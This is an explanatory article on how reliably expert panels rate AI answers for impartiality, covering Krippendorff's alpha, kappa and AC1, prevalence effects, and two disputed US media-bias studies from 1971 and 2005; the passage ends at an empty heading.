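# How reliably expert panels can judge whether an AI answer is impartial

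## What is rated and how agreement between raters is measured

An impartiality rating is a person's judgement of whether a text favours one side of a contested matter. News organisations, evaluation companies and AI developers collect and publish such ratings of AI systems' answers about politics, conflict and public policy. Some then build an automated judge, an AI model set up to give the ratings that human raters would give. How far the published results can be trusted depends on whether different people, judging separately, rate the same answer alike, and on whether they are really rating impartiality. Statisticians have had tools for measuring agreement since the 1950s and still argue over them, but no statistic can establish whether the raters are judging impartiality or something else.

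In an invented example, a resident of a city with a congestion charge asks an AI system whether the charge has worked. The system answers, "The charge raised £40 million last year. Traffic in the centre has fallen by 12 per cent since it began. Readings at all three air-quality stations have improved. The city's largest hospital supports keeping it." Every sentence is true, but the answer omits that traffic on the ring road rose over the same period, that small shops inside the zone report lower takings, and that low-paid drivers lose a larger share of their income to the charge than anyone else. A fact-checker would pass the answer, though an opponent of the charge would say it was written to promote the scheme.

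Accuracy is a property of single sentences, which a rater can usually check against a document. If the answer had put the fall in traffic at 20 per cent, the rater could mark that sentence wrong without having any opinion about the charge. Distortion means changing what an answer's source says or implies, through error, omission, altered quotation or framing. If the answer cites a council report that gives the ring-road figure right beside the figure for the centre, leaving out the ring-road figure distorts the report. The same omission would not be distortion if the report never mentioned the ring road, although the resident would be no better informed. Editorialisation means adding words that imply a view or value judgement not found in the cited source, as when an answer credits the charge with "finally making the centre liveable" and cites a table of traffic counts.

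Impartiality, or neutrality, means not favouring one side of a contested matter, but researchers define this in different ways. Some have raters look for missing viewpoints, others have them look for loaded wording, and others count an answer as neutral if people on both sides approve of it. A figure for "impartial answers" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which definition was used. The congestion answer, for example, would pass a test for loaded wording but fail one for missing viewpoints.

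Impartiality is also the hardest of these properties to check, because the rater has to compare the answer with a better one that nobody has written. The rater must decide which of the omitted facts mattered, and whether the question is contested among informed people or only among people who have not looked into it. A rater who adds the shopkeepers' complaint for balance may be correcting a slant or giving a weak claim more room than it deserves. Organisations turn to experts because these judgements require knowledge, but the judgements also leave room for the expert's own opinion.

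### Reliability and validity

A rater judges an item against set criteria, and a codebook is the written set of rules and examples that raters use. Reliability is the degree to which independent raters give the same item the same rating. Validity is the degree to which a rating measures what its users say it measures. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, as would happen if five raters all passed the one-sided congestion answer using a codebook meant to catch one-sidedness.

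Reliability comes first in practice because researchers can test it. Klaus Krippendorff argues in *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis* that researchers cannot, even in principle, check the accuracy of primary data, because they can inspect the world only by making more observations of it. They can, however, find out whether a second set of observers would have produced the same data. Impartiality also poses a practical problem, because there is no reference instrument against which to calibrate a rater.

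Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), a survey of the field's methods, Artstein and Poesio explain that if raters are inconsistent, then some of them are wrong or the codebook does not suit the material. They add that two witnesses to an event may agree because they share a prejudice.

Matching ratings are evidence of reliability only under certain conditions. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, require that raters work separately from common instructions, that the items be a random or nearly random sample of the material, and that similar raters could be found elsewhere. Expert panels have difficulty meeting these conditions. Artstein and Poesio point out that experts who have collaborated for years may agree because they know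 the purpose of the research, in which case nobody else could reproduce their ratings from the codebook alone. They raise a similar objection to raters who discuss hard cases or decide them by majority vote.

Such procedures produce an adjudicated label, the single verdict recorded after a senior rater or a vote settles a disagreement. Agreement has to be measured from the ratings people gave before that step, even though the adjudicated label may well be better than either of them.

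### Krippendorff's alpha, step by step

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters match, but some matches happen by chance. Two raters who toss coins to answer a yes-or-no question will match on about half the items, and two who choose at random among three categories will match on about a third. If both raters say "yes" at random 95 per cent of the time, without reading anything, they will match on about 90.5 per cent.

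Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing disagreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is the amount that would result if the same ratings were assigned to the items at random. Alpha is 1 when raters never disagree, 0 when they disagree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they disagree more often than that.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with two raters, Meg and Owen, and ten items. The items could be AI answers, rated 1 for "one-sided" and 0 for "not one-sided". Answers with the same pair of ratings share a row.

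| Answers | Meg's rating | Owen's rating |
|---|---|---|
| No. 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No. 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Nos. 1, 3 and 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Nos. 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 | 0 | 0 |

Meg and Owen differ on answers 1, 3, 6 and 9, so the observed disagreement is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. The expected disagreement is the chance that two ratings differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from all twenty (fourteen 0s and six 1s). That chance is (14/20 × 6/19) + (6/20 × 14/19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.400/0.442, or about 0.095. It is low because Meg and Owen matched on 60 per cent of the answers, only slightly more than the nearly 56 per cent expected if their ratings were shuffled at random.

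For two raters and two categories the whole calculation shrinks to one line. With n ratings in all, of which n₀ are 0s and n₁ are 1s, and with s items on which the raters split:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × s ÷ (n₀ × n₁)

In the example that is 1 − (19 × 4) ÷ (14 × 6), which again gives 0.095.

The chance term is calculated from all the ratings pooled together, regardless of who gave them. Owen flagged four answers and Meg flagged two, and the calculation counts this difference in strictness as disagreement. This is appropriate for finding out whether a new pair of raters would give the same results, since that question isn't about Owen and Meg in particular.

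### Several raters, missing ratings and graded scales

Real panels rarely have every expert rate every answer. An organisation may have thirty experts and send each answer to three who know the subject, which leaves most cells in the table of ratings blank.

Alpha can still be calculated when some ratings are missing because it uses pairs of ratings within an item. An item with four ratings yields twelve ordered pairs, and Krippendorff weights each pair by one third, so the item counts as four ratings in the total. An item with three ratings yields six pairs, each weighted by one half. An item with one rating yields no pairs and is excluded. In his example, four raters judge twelve items, but seven of the 48 possible ratings are missing. One of the remaining 41 is the only rating for its item, so the calculation uses 40, and alpha for unordered categories is 0.743.

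When raters use a graded scale, such as 1 (favours one side heavily) to 5 (favours neither), a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The calculation therefore multiplies every disagreement, observed and expected, by the squared distance between the two scores. If the steps of the scale are equal, the distance is the difference between the scores, so 1 against 5 counts sixteen times as much as 4 against 5. If the scores are only ranks, the distance is the number of ratings that fall between the two ranks, plus half of those on the two ranks themselves. Neighbouring ranks are then further apart the more often raters use them.

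Measured agreement depends on how the scores are treated. On the same 40 ratings, Krippendorff gets an agreement of 0.743 when he treats the scores as unordered categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as evenly spaced numbers.

The gap can be much wider. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five raters read 40 newspaper articles about an election and judged whether the tone made the challenger look like a sure loser (0), somewhat competitive (1), competitive (2) or a likely winner (3), though not everyone rated every article. Alpha was 0.76 when the scores were treated as ranks and 0.48 when they were treated as unordered categories. The raters matched exactly in about 63 per cent of the weighted pairs and differed by a single step in nearly all the rest, which is decent agreement on a graded scale but poor agreement on the exact category. The same problem arises when someone collects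 graded ratings of AI answers but publishes a pass rate. Two ratings one step apart become a complete disagreement if they fall on opposite sides of the pass mark, so the alpha for the graded scores no longer describes agreement on the pass-or-fail judgements behind the published rate.

The same example shows how uncertain an alpha from 40 items is. Hayes and Krippendorff randomly resampled the rating pairs 10,000 times, and 95 per cent of the resulting alphas lay between 0.71 and 0.81. They estimated a probability of about 95 per cent that the true alpha was below 0.80, a minimum that a study might require.

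### Where 0.80 and 0.667 come from

Published studies often treat 0.80 as good reliability and 0.667, usually rounded to 0.67, as the minimum acceptable. Artstein and Poesio trace both figures to a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff. Jean Carletta relayed his advice to computational linguists in 1996, reporting that content analysts took values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as grounds for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff had offered the lower figure very cautiously, and by 2004 he regarded 0.80 as the minimum for any serious purpose and called even that "a pretty low standard". Kimberly Neuendorf wrote in a 2002 textbook that 0.90 would be acceptable to everyone and 0.80 to most people, with no consensus below that.

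Both numbers are conventions, and other fields use different ones. Medical researchers often use a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.4 to 0.6 counts as "moderate" agreement and 0.6 to 0.8 as "substantial". A value of 0.55 is therefore acceptable on that scale but too low to use under the conventions above. Readers need both the coefficient and the scale to interpret a phrase like "moderate agreement", which the BBC used to describe the journalists who rated AI answers for it.

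The threshold for acceptable agreement should depend on how far raters can fall short of perfect agreement before their ratings become unsuitable for the intended use. A study of broad trends over thousands of answers can tolerate more noise than a published list of individual answers that the raters found biased. A statistical test showing that agreement beats chance cannot replace this threshold, because trained people reading the same text will nearly always pass it.

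### When the fault is rare

Prevalence, the share of items that have the feature being rated, has a large effect on alpha. Readers need to understand this effect because in many evaluations, raters find the fault they are looking for in only a small share of answers.

Two raters might each judge 1,000 AI answers and flag the ones they find one-sided. They might flag few answers in one batch and many in another.

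| | Flags rare | Flags common |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag | 25 | 460 |
| Raters split | 80 | 80 |
| Both raters clear | 895 | 460 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Expected disagreement | 0.122 | 0.500 |
| Alpha | 0.34 | 0.84 |

When flags are rare, the 2,000 pooled ratings consist of 130 flags (two for each of the 25 answers both raters flagged, plus one for each of the 80 on which they split) and 1,870 clearances. Two ratings drawn at random from this pool would differ 12.2 per cent of the time. The raters differed on 8 per cent of answers, so alpha is 1 − 0.080/0.122, or about 0.34. When flags are common, the pool contains 1,000 flags and 1,000 clearances, random pairs differ half the time, and the same 80 splits give an alpha of about 0.84.

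Artstein and Poesio think it is fair to give such different scores to raters who disagreed equally often, and their algebra explains why. When one category is rare, a chance-corrected coefficient is close to the proportion of one rater's items in that category that the other rater also put there. If the 80 splits fall evenly, each rater in the batch with rare flags flagged 65 answers, and the other flagged 25 of those, or 38 per cent. A small correction lowers this to 0.34. More than six in ten of either rater's flags would have disappeared if the other had judged the answers instead. When flags are common, each rater flagged 500 answers and the other flagged 460 of those. Overall agreement is 92 per cent in both batches, but when flags are rare, nearly all of it comes from answers that neither rater flagged.

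If the disagreements split evenly between the two raters, each would report that 6.5 per cent of answers were one-sided. The overall rate would look reproducible, even though fewer than half of the answers flagged by one rater were also flagged by the other. The published rate also depends on how the publisher counts disagreements. It is 2.5 per cent if both raters must flag an answer and 10.5 per cent if one flag is enough. This makes alpha values, such as those the evaluation company Forum AI publishes for its expert panel, hard to interpret without the share of answers flagged.

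### The dispute over correcting for chance

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to this behaviour in 1990 and called it a paradox. They were writing about kappa, an older coefficient that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two raters. Kappa also subtracts chance agreement, but it estimates chance from how often each rater uses each category, whereas alpha pools all the ratings. With either coefficient, raters can agree on nine items in ten and still score near zero because one category is much more common than the other.

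The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that avoids the effect. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, explain it for two raters and two categories. Two raters who both guess will agree half the time, but raters do not guess on every item, so Gwet multiplies that half by an estimate of how likely a rater is to be guessing. He bases the estimate on how evenly the ratings are split between the two categories, since a more even split suggests harder items and more guessing. If p is the share of items flagged, averaged across the two raters, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p).

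When flags are rare, p is 0.065 and chance agreement under AC1 is 12.2 per cent, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.122) ÷ (1 − 0.122), or about 0.91. Under alpha, chance agreement on the same data is 87.8 per cent, which is roughly AC1's figure for chance disagreement. When flags are common, chance agreement is one half under both methods, and both coefficients are 0.84. The choice of coefficient therefore matters only when the ratings are lopsided, but in those cases it can determine whether a study passes or fails.

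Two measures of agreement can give very different results for the same ratings. In *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Liu (2026) had two trained raters score 200 short speeches from the British House of Commons. On respect for social groups, where about nine speeches in ten got the middle score, AC1 was 0.94 and weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, was 0.25. On how well speakers justified their positions, the figures were 0.78 and 0.12. Liu had registered weighted kappa in advance as the main measure, with AC1 as a safeguard, but switched the order after kappa came out low despite high agreement, and reported both. The raters look dependable on AC1, but the kappa of 0.12 reflects a real disagreement. One rater gave the top score for justification to 9.5 per cent of speeches and the other to 0.5 per cent, so they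 had little common view of which speeches stood out.

The broadest critique of chance correction is by Zhao, Liu and Deng (2012), who examined 22 measures of agreement in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*. They argue that subtracting as much chance agreement as alpha or kappa does is justified only if raters guess on purpose and as often as possible. In their illustration, two raters draw coloured marbles before each item, guess if the colours match, and read the text only if they don't. Actual raters try to be right and guess reluctantly, when an item is too hard for them. On this view, chance agreement should rise with the difficulty of the task, but Feng and Zhao report from an experiment and a simulation that the chance term in alpha shrinks as the task gets harder.

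They also object, correctly, that alpha falls as the sample grows, all else equal, but this matters very little for most evaluations. By the formula they quote from Gwet, the effect is about half of Meg and Owen's 0.095, and with 1,000 answers it is too small to show at three decimal places.

Critics of chance correction have also tested the coefficients on material with a known right answer. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, and the experimenters grouped their ratings into 384 sessions that varied in difficulty, in the number of categories and in how lopsided the categories were. Raw agreement accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in true reliability, AC1 for 72 per cent, and alpha and kappa for 31 per cent. Measured chance agreement averaged 13 per cent, far below what alpha's formula assumes.

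That result counts against the assumption that raters guess as much as they can. But the experimenters defined true reliability as raw agreement minus the agreement due to guessing, and there was little guessing, so raw agreement was bound to track true reliability. The raters were also judging the lengths of bars, which can be checked. Impartiality ratings have no answer key, so nobody can tell which agreements came from guessing and which from judgment.

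Krippendorff conceded little. In a 2013 commentary, quoted in the rejoinder *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, he attributed most of the alleged paradoxes to "strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language". Feng and Zhao report that he later defined reliability as the ability to rely on data for a purpose, and argued that whether raters found the work easy has no bearing on it. *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, quotes a similar definition from him, "the ability to rely on something". He also argued that when nearly every item falls into one category, the data carry too little information to show that raters can tell the categories apart, and that AC1 does not in general correct for chance. Feng and Zhao answer that he changed his definition, since he wrote in 2011 that alpha measures agreement among observers, and that the paradox persists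 even in data that meet his own standard for sufficient information.

The two camps disagree largely because they want to measure different things. Raw agreement shows how often a second rater would confirm the verdict on a randomly chosen answer, and AC1 stays close to it. Finding out whether raters can identify the one-sided answers requires a measure that depends on the flags, and AC1 is a poor one. If the raters in the rare-flag batch never flagged the same answer, leaving 80 splits, 920 shared clearances and no shared flags, raw agreement would still be 92 per cent and AC1 would still be 0.91, slightly higher than before, but alpha would drop to −0.04.

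In ratings of impartiality, the flagged answers are usually the result that matters. This is a reason to use alpha or a simpler measure, the share of one rater's flags that another rater confirms. But critics are right that when one rating is much more common than the other, a low alpha does not prove that raters were guessing. Publishing how many answers both raters flagged, only one flagged, and neither flagged lets readers calculate whichever coefficient they trust.

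### High agreement on a shared error

In the congestion charge example, suppose everyone on the panel lives in the city centre and commutes by bicycle. They read a hundred answers about the charge, flag the ones that call motorists selfish or the council corrupt, and pass the four-sentence answer because they notice nothing missing. Their alpha could be 0.95 even though none of them has thought about traffic on the ring road.

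Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* that raters who share the same interpretive limitations, or who consistently apply a wrong category, can reach high reliability without a valid result. Adding more raters of the same kind does not help, because averaging only removes errors that point in different directions, and the cyclists' errors all point one way. Professional training can have a similar effect on experts, because it gives them a shared sense of which considerations are serious.

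A codebook can also introduce the same error. Suppose a team wants to raise an alpha of 0.4, so it replaces "flag answers that favour one side" with "flag answers that contain an insult or a superlative". Agreement will rise sharply, because people can spot superlatives. Every rater will pass the congestion answer, which contains neither. The new rule makes the ratings more reliable by having raters judge something other than impartiality, but the published alpha will show only the higher agreement.

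The strength of raters' agreement as evidence therefore depends partly on who the raters are. Artstein and Poesio describe two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to advise buying and a pessimist who tends to advise selling. They will agree less often than two like-minded analysts, but when they do agree on a stock, their advice deserves more confidence because their known leanings cannot explain the match. Similarly, a motorist and a cyclist who both call an answer about the charge fair give better evidence than two cyclists who do, even if the mixed pair's alpha over a hundred answers is lower. Choosing a panel for the highest possible agreement might mean giving up this kind of evidence.

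Agreement is also used to test automated judges, with the same limitation. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could pass as one more rater by substituting it for each human rater in turn and checking whether the group's alpha stayed within a set margin. The model passed on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset but failed on PolitiFact, a collection of political fact-checks. Such a test can show that a model fits into a group, but not that the group was right, so a model that had picked up the raters' blind spot would pass. Marston and colleagues also note that a model may reach the same label as humans by relying on surface keywords, and then go wrong when the wording changes.

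### What low agreement can mean

A low alpha can result from an ambiguous task, several valid interpretations, or inconsistent raters, according to He and colleagues. For impartiality, these amount to a vague codebook, a real difference of values, and carelessness. Each calls for a different remedy, but alpha does not indicate which cause is present.

In one part of Liu's study, raters disagreed because the codebook was vague. The two raters also scored whether speakers engaged with opposing arguments. One gave the top score to 47.5 per cent of speeches and the other to 1 per cent. Agreement was 0.48 by AC1 and 0.05 by weighted kappa. Liu found that one rater gave credit for any substantive engagement with an opposing view, while the other reserved the top score for explicit rebuttals of a position the speaker had named. Both readings of the rule were defensible. Four AI models using the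 same codebook also disagreed with one another over the same kinds of speech, which suggests that the wording caused the problem. The remedy is to rewrite the rule, add worked examples from the disputed cases and test it again on new items.

Careless raters will contradict their colleagues, and also their own earlier ratings when they see the same answers again. Their errors will follow no pattern. This random disagreement may do limited harm. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations in which Reidsma and Carletta found that a machine-learning system can often learn the right pattern from very noisy labels, as long as the noise is random. Labels with higher agreement can do more harm if the remaining disagreements are systematic.

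Disagreements that come from raters' values are systematic, so each rater will give the same rating next month. One rater may hold that an answer about the congestion charge must mention what it costs the low-paid, because the argument is about fairness. Another may hold that the question was whether the charge had worked, which means whether it cut traffic, and that the cost to drivers is a separate subject. A more precise codebook can make them agree, but only by making one rater's view the rule. If a senior rater decides instead, the dataset will contain only the adjudicated label, "impartial" or "not impartial", with no record that two careful raters disagreed about what a fair answer should include.

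## Two disputed measurements of bias in American news, 1971 and 2005

Researchers in the United States measured slant in the news long before there were AI answers to rate, and two of their measurements became famous. Edith Efron, a writer for the magazine *TV Guide*, counted the words that television networks broadcast for and against the candidates in the 1968 presidential election. Other researchers repeated her coding and got a different result. In 2005 the political scientist Tim Groseclose and the economist Jeffrey Milyo scored news outlets by the think tanks and pressure groups they cited. Others could repeat that count, but critics denied that it measured bias.

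### Efron's count of words

For *The News Twisters* (1971), Efron took about 100,000 words from the evening news of each of the three networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, in the last weeks of the campaign. Using her own judgement, she picked out the passages that expressed an opinion about a candidate, classified each as for or against him, and counted the words. She included a reporter's aside, a voter's complaint and an attack by the rival candidate in the same total.

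| Network | For Nixon | Against Nixon | For Humphrey | Against Humphrey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 869 | 7,493 | 4,218 | 3,569 |
| CBS | 320 | 5,300 | 2,388 | 2,083 |
| NBC | 431 | 4,234 | 1,852 | 2,655 |

On these figures, 8.7 per cent of the opinion about Richard Nixon, the Republican, was favourable, compared with about half of the opinion about Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat. Efron concluded that the networks followed "the elitist-liberal-left line in all controversies".

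Her unit, the word of opinion, is hard to apply. Suppose a reporter says, "Mr Humphrey told a crowd in Detroit that Mr Nixon was hiding from a debate because he had no answers on the war. The crowd cheered." All 15 words of the reported attack count against Nixon, although the reporter endorsed none of them. A second rater might add the three words about the cheering, and a third might call the whole passage a neutral account of a speech. If Nixon answers "That is nonsense" in the next item, only three words count for him, because the method weighs opinions by their length.

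The percentages also leave out everything that Efron did not class as opinion. She counted about 35,000 words of opinion on the two men, out of roughly 300,000. Coverage that consisted mostly of travel schedules and poll results could still be 91 per cent hostile to Nixon by her measure.

Efron defended counting other people's words on the grounds that the networks choose whose words to broadcast. Her standard was the Fairness Doctrine, a federal rule that then required broadcasters to air opposing views on controversial issues, and a network could break it without its reporters saying anything partisan. She continued the argument in a second book, *How CBS Tried to Kill a Book* (1972). Her premise is sound. The broadcasting historian Erik Barnouw wrote in a foreword to *Television Network News* (Adams and Schreibman, 1978) that cutting the day's events down to 23 minutes distorts them even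 when editors act with complete integrity. But to show that the selection was partisan, Efron needed to know what a fair selection would have contained, and she assumed roughly equal numbers of words. If one candidate spends the autumn attacking and the other avoiding controversy, an accurate record of the campaign will contain more words against the second candidate.

Robert Stevenson, Richard Eisinger, Barry Feinberg and Alan Kotok tested Efron's finding in *Untwisting The News Twisters* (1973). They recoded network coverage of the 1968 campaign and did not reproduce the heavy bias against Nixon. Careless errors could hardly explain the difference. Efron counted nearly 17 words against Nixon on CBS for every word in his favour, so to reach anything like balance, another rater would have to find far more praise or classify most of the hostile words as neutral. Either change would require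 a different idea of what counts as an opinion about a candidate.

The failed replication means that Efron's percentages describe how one person read the broadcasts and are not a usable measurement of the broadcasts themselves. It does not prove that the networks were fair, because a codebook that treats every quoted attack as neutral would miss the fault Efron was looking for, a newsroom quoting only one side's attacks.

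Later researchers changed the unit of measurement. C. Richard Hofstetter's study of the 1972 campaign, *Bias in the News*, reported the share of stories and airtime that was favourable, neutral or unfavourable to each candidate, and so kept neutral material in the total. In Adams and Schreibman's volume, Thomas Patterson urged researchers to report reliability and validity, and George Comstock and Robin Cobbey discussed how hard it is to study bias without an objective standard of fairness.

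### Scoring outlets by the groups they cite

Groseclose and Milyo inferred the political leaning of think tanks from which members of Congress cited them. They designed the method so that nobody had to decide whether a passage favoured one side, or even whether a think tank was liberal or conservative.

For *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), Groseclose and Milyo began with a list of 200 prominent think tanks and policy groups. They and their assistants searched congressional speeches from 1993 to 2002 for citations of these groups, and noted the voting score of each member who cited one. The scores came from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal lobbying organisation that rates members from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. Groseclose and Milyo adjusted the scores so they could be compared across years and between chambers. Members citing the Heritage Foundation had an average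 score of 20.0, those citing the Brookings Institution 53.3, and those citing the Children's Defense Fund 82.0.

The assistants then counted citations of the same groups in the news content of twenty outlets, leaving out editorials, letters and book reviews. To keep only the cases in which someone had treated the group as a disinterested expert, they dropped a citation if the speaker or journalist mentioned the group only to criticise it, or gave it a label such as "conservative".

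A statistical model connects the two sets of counts. It gives the probability that a member of Congress with voting score x will cite group j, out of all the groups, as

exp(aⱼ + bⱼx) ÷ the sum of exp(aₖ + bₖx) over every group k

Here aⱼ stands for the group's general appeal, and bⱼ for how much that appeal grows as the person citing it becomes more liberal. The same formula applies to a news outlet, except that its score, c, is unknown. A computer searches for the values of a, b and c that make the observed citations most probable.

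Only differences between the b values matter, so the authors set Heritage's to zero and estimated Brookings's at 0.038. The average Democrat in Congress scored 84.3 and the average Republican 16.1, a difference of 68.2 points. The Democrat's odds of citing Brookings rather than Heritage are therefore about 13 times the Republican's (exp(0.038 × 68.2) ≈ 13).

Finding an outlet's score means running this calculation backwards. Suppose, for illustration, that a member who scores 16.1 cites Brookings and Heritage equally often. An outlet that cites Brookings four times as often as Heritage would score 16.1 + ln(4) ÷ 0.038, or about 53. One that cites Brookings eight times as often would score about 71. The actual estimate does this for 44 groups at once, with the less-cited ones combined into six bundles.

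To judge whether an outlet was left or right of centre, "A Measure of Media Bias" compared its score with 50.1, an estimate of the average American voter's score. The estimate was the average of House and Senate scores for 1995 to 1999, with senators weighted by the population of their states and imaginary, very liberal members added for Washington, D.C., which has no vote in Congress.

| Outlet (news content only) | Estimated score |
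|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 85.1 |
| *New York Times* | 73.7 |
| *CBS Evening News* | 73.7 |
| NPR *Morning Edition* | 66.3 |
| *USA Today* | 63.4 |
| Drudge Report | 60.4 |
| *Newshour with Jim Lehrer* | 55.8 |
| Fox News *Special Report* | 39.7 |
| *Washington Times* | 35.4 |
| Average of all twenty outlets | 62.6 |

Eighteen of the twenty outlets scored to the left of 50.1. The *New York Times* was about as liberal as the speeches of Joe Lieberman, a moderate Democratic senator who scored 74.2. Every outlet except the *Wall Street Journal* scored between the average Republican and the average Democrat.

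Raters should find it much easier to agree on whether an article cites Brookings than on whether it favours Nixon. Groseclose and Milyo acknowledge that the coding was somewhat subjective, and they hired assistants so that supporters of Al Gore and of George W. Bush each handled about half the data. This may balance the raters' leanings, but they report no coefficient for how well the raters agreed, so confidence in the count depends on the task being simple.

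Even with a simple task, the researchers had to choose a unit to count, and the choice affected the results. When they counted the sentences devoted to each group instead of the citations, ABC's *Good Morning America* fell from 56.1 to 45.4, moving from left of centre to right of it, and the *Washington Times* rose from 35.4 to 48.0. An early version of the paper gave both units about equal attention. The researchers later dropped sentences, partly because a few very long quotations can dominate the data. Such quotations put the obscure Alexis de Tocqueville Institute thirteenth in Congress by sentences, when it was fifty-eighth by citations. But the researchers also objected that sentences gave results at odds with common wisdom, such as a *Washington Times* more liberal than *Good Morning America*. Checking a measure against common wisdom is reasonable, but it weakens any later claim that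 the measure independently confirms what people already believed about those outlets.

### Why reporters and politicians cite the same group

The linguist Mark Liberman attacked the formula itself in Language Log's *Linguistics, politics, mathematics* (2005). For a member with a voting score of 0, the ideological term, bⱼx, is zero for every group. The most conservative politicians therefore seem to ignore ideology and choose groups by general appeal alone, while the most liberal care about ideology a great deal. Liberman called this "preposterous". In his example, an arch-conservative is equally happy to cite the Bleeding Heart Institution or the Red Meat Foundation, two think tanks that each have a general appeal of 100.

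The objection doesn't undermine the scores, because the model doesn't require the two groups to have the same *a*. If conservatives prefer Red Meat, its estimated *a* will be higher, say 140, and the arch-conservative will then value it at 140 and its rival at 100. Readers pointed out to Liberman that the oddity disappears if the scale runs from −1 to 1. He replied that the published scale runs from 0 to 100 and that he would be surprised if this had not affected the results. But moving the zero point only transfers a constant from one term to the other, which changes neither the predicted citations nor each outlet's position relative to Congress. Liberman was right, however, that *a* mixes a group's reputation with its appeal to conservatives and so can't serve as a measure of quality.

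A more damaging criticism is that the method assumes journalists and politicians choose whom to cite in the same way. If their reasons differ, a difference in citations need not reflect a difference in ideology. Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, gives the example of reporters who want a specialist to explain a technical point about taxes. They may call the liberal Center on Budget and Policy Priorities because its analysts are well regarded, and feel no need for a conservative reply. Reporters may also quote the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, in a story about racism without looking for an opponent. If more of the recognised specialists work at liberal groups, the method will count reporters' preference for specialists as liberal bias.

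Politicians, too, seem to cite groups for reasons the model leaves out. Members of Congress who cited the American Civil Liberties Union had an average score of 49.8, very slightly to the right of the average voter. Conservatives liked to mention its opposition to a campaign finance bill, and one Republican senator, Mitch McConnell, accounted for more than an eighth of its citations. Without him the average is 55.9. Groseclose and Milyo reran their analysis without the organisation, and the outlets' scores hardly moved. The case still shows a politician citing a group because its support was surprising rather than because he shared its outlook.

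The authors had heard the objection about expertise more often than any other. They replied that it holds only if journalists care more about quality than legislators do and the liberal groups are better. If only one of these is true, the error is in the opposite direction. They also added three rough indicators of scholarly quality to the model: whether a group invites the public to join, whether its staff have titles such as "fellow" or "economist", and whether its headquarters are away from K Street, the Washington street known for lobbying firms. This changed the average outlet's score by less than three points.

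This reply depends on how good the indicators are. Nyhan notes that conservative think tanks had deliberately copied the outward features of older research institutes, and that the indicators put the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group, in the same category as the RAND Corporation. Controlling for job titles does little to account for whose analysts a tax reporter would trust.

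Groups also differ in whom they try to reach. Heritage works hard to influence legislators, so members of Congress may cite it more than reporters do for that reason. Groseclose answered this in his book *Left Turn* (2011) by pointing to a separate measure by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who searched newspapers for phrases typical of Republican or Democratic speeches. He argued that such worries matter little in practice if two different methods agree. But the two measures had only six outlets in common. Nyhan found a correlation of 0.36 across the six, 0.94 without the *Wall Street Journal*, and −0.90 if the *Washington Times* was dropped instead. Groseclose had a reason to exclude the *Journal*, since Gentzkow and Shapiro's software may have picked up its opinion articles. Still, because dropping a single newspaper can reverse the correlation, it gives almost no support to either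 measure.

### Different years and one influential group

The outlets' scores also came from different periods. The count for *CBS Evening News* ran from 1990 to 2003, while the one for the *Wall Street Journal* covered four months of 2002. The *New York Times* data ran from July 2001 to May 2002, when coverage of the September 11 attacks and the government's response filled the news. Nyhan describes how such coverage could distort the scores. A story on the treatment of prisoners might quote a Bush administration official and then Amnesty International. Because the official is not on the list of groups, the method would count only the citation of Amnesty, an organisation to the left of centre, even though the story quoted both sides.

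In *Shifting Ideologies?* (2011), Gasper reanalysed the original data in overlapping four-year periods. Every outlet he analysed looked more moderate or more conservative in the later periods. In passages quoted in Good Authority's *More on the Groseclose-Milyo Measure of Media Bias* (2011), he reports finding liberal outlets in the early 1990s and conservative ones by the start of the next decade. The citation counts can't show whether the outlets shifted or whether the issues before Congress changed which groups its members found useful.

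He also tried removing the National Taxpayers Union, the group that members of Congress cited most. In the original data, they cited it 566 times and the media cited it 63 times. Without it, the outlets' average score fell by nearly nine points. The same drop would lower the published average from 62.6 to about 54, much closer to the centre.

This result is hard to reconcile with Groseclose and Milyo's general defence of their list. They had argued that including too many conservative groups would not bias the scores, just as measuring too many tall people would not change the ratio of arm length to height. The comparison holds if the model correctly describes how people choose whom to cite, in which case leaving out one group should change the scores only by chance. A drop of nine points suggests that Congress had some special reason for citing the taxpayers' group that reporters did not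 share.

In *Left Turn*, Groseclose told critics that anyone who had found a serious flaw could correct it, redo the analysis and publish the result. Gasper did much of this for the time periods and the list of groups. The central assumption can't be corrected this way, as Nyhan points out, because without it a newspaper can't be placed on a scale made from congressional votes. More citations or more careful raters would not help, since critics of the 2005 study could accept every citation in the dataset and still reject the conclusion. Efron's count had a different problem, which was that it did not hold up when other people read the same coverage.

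### Where to put the centre

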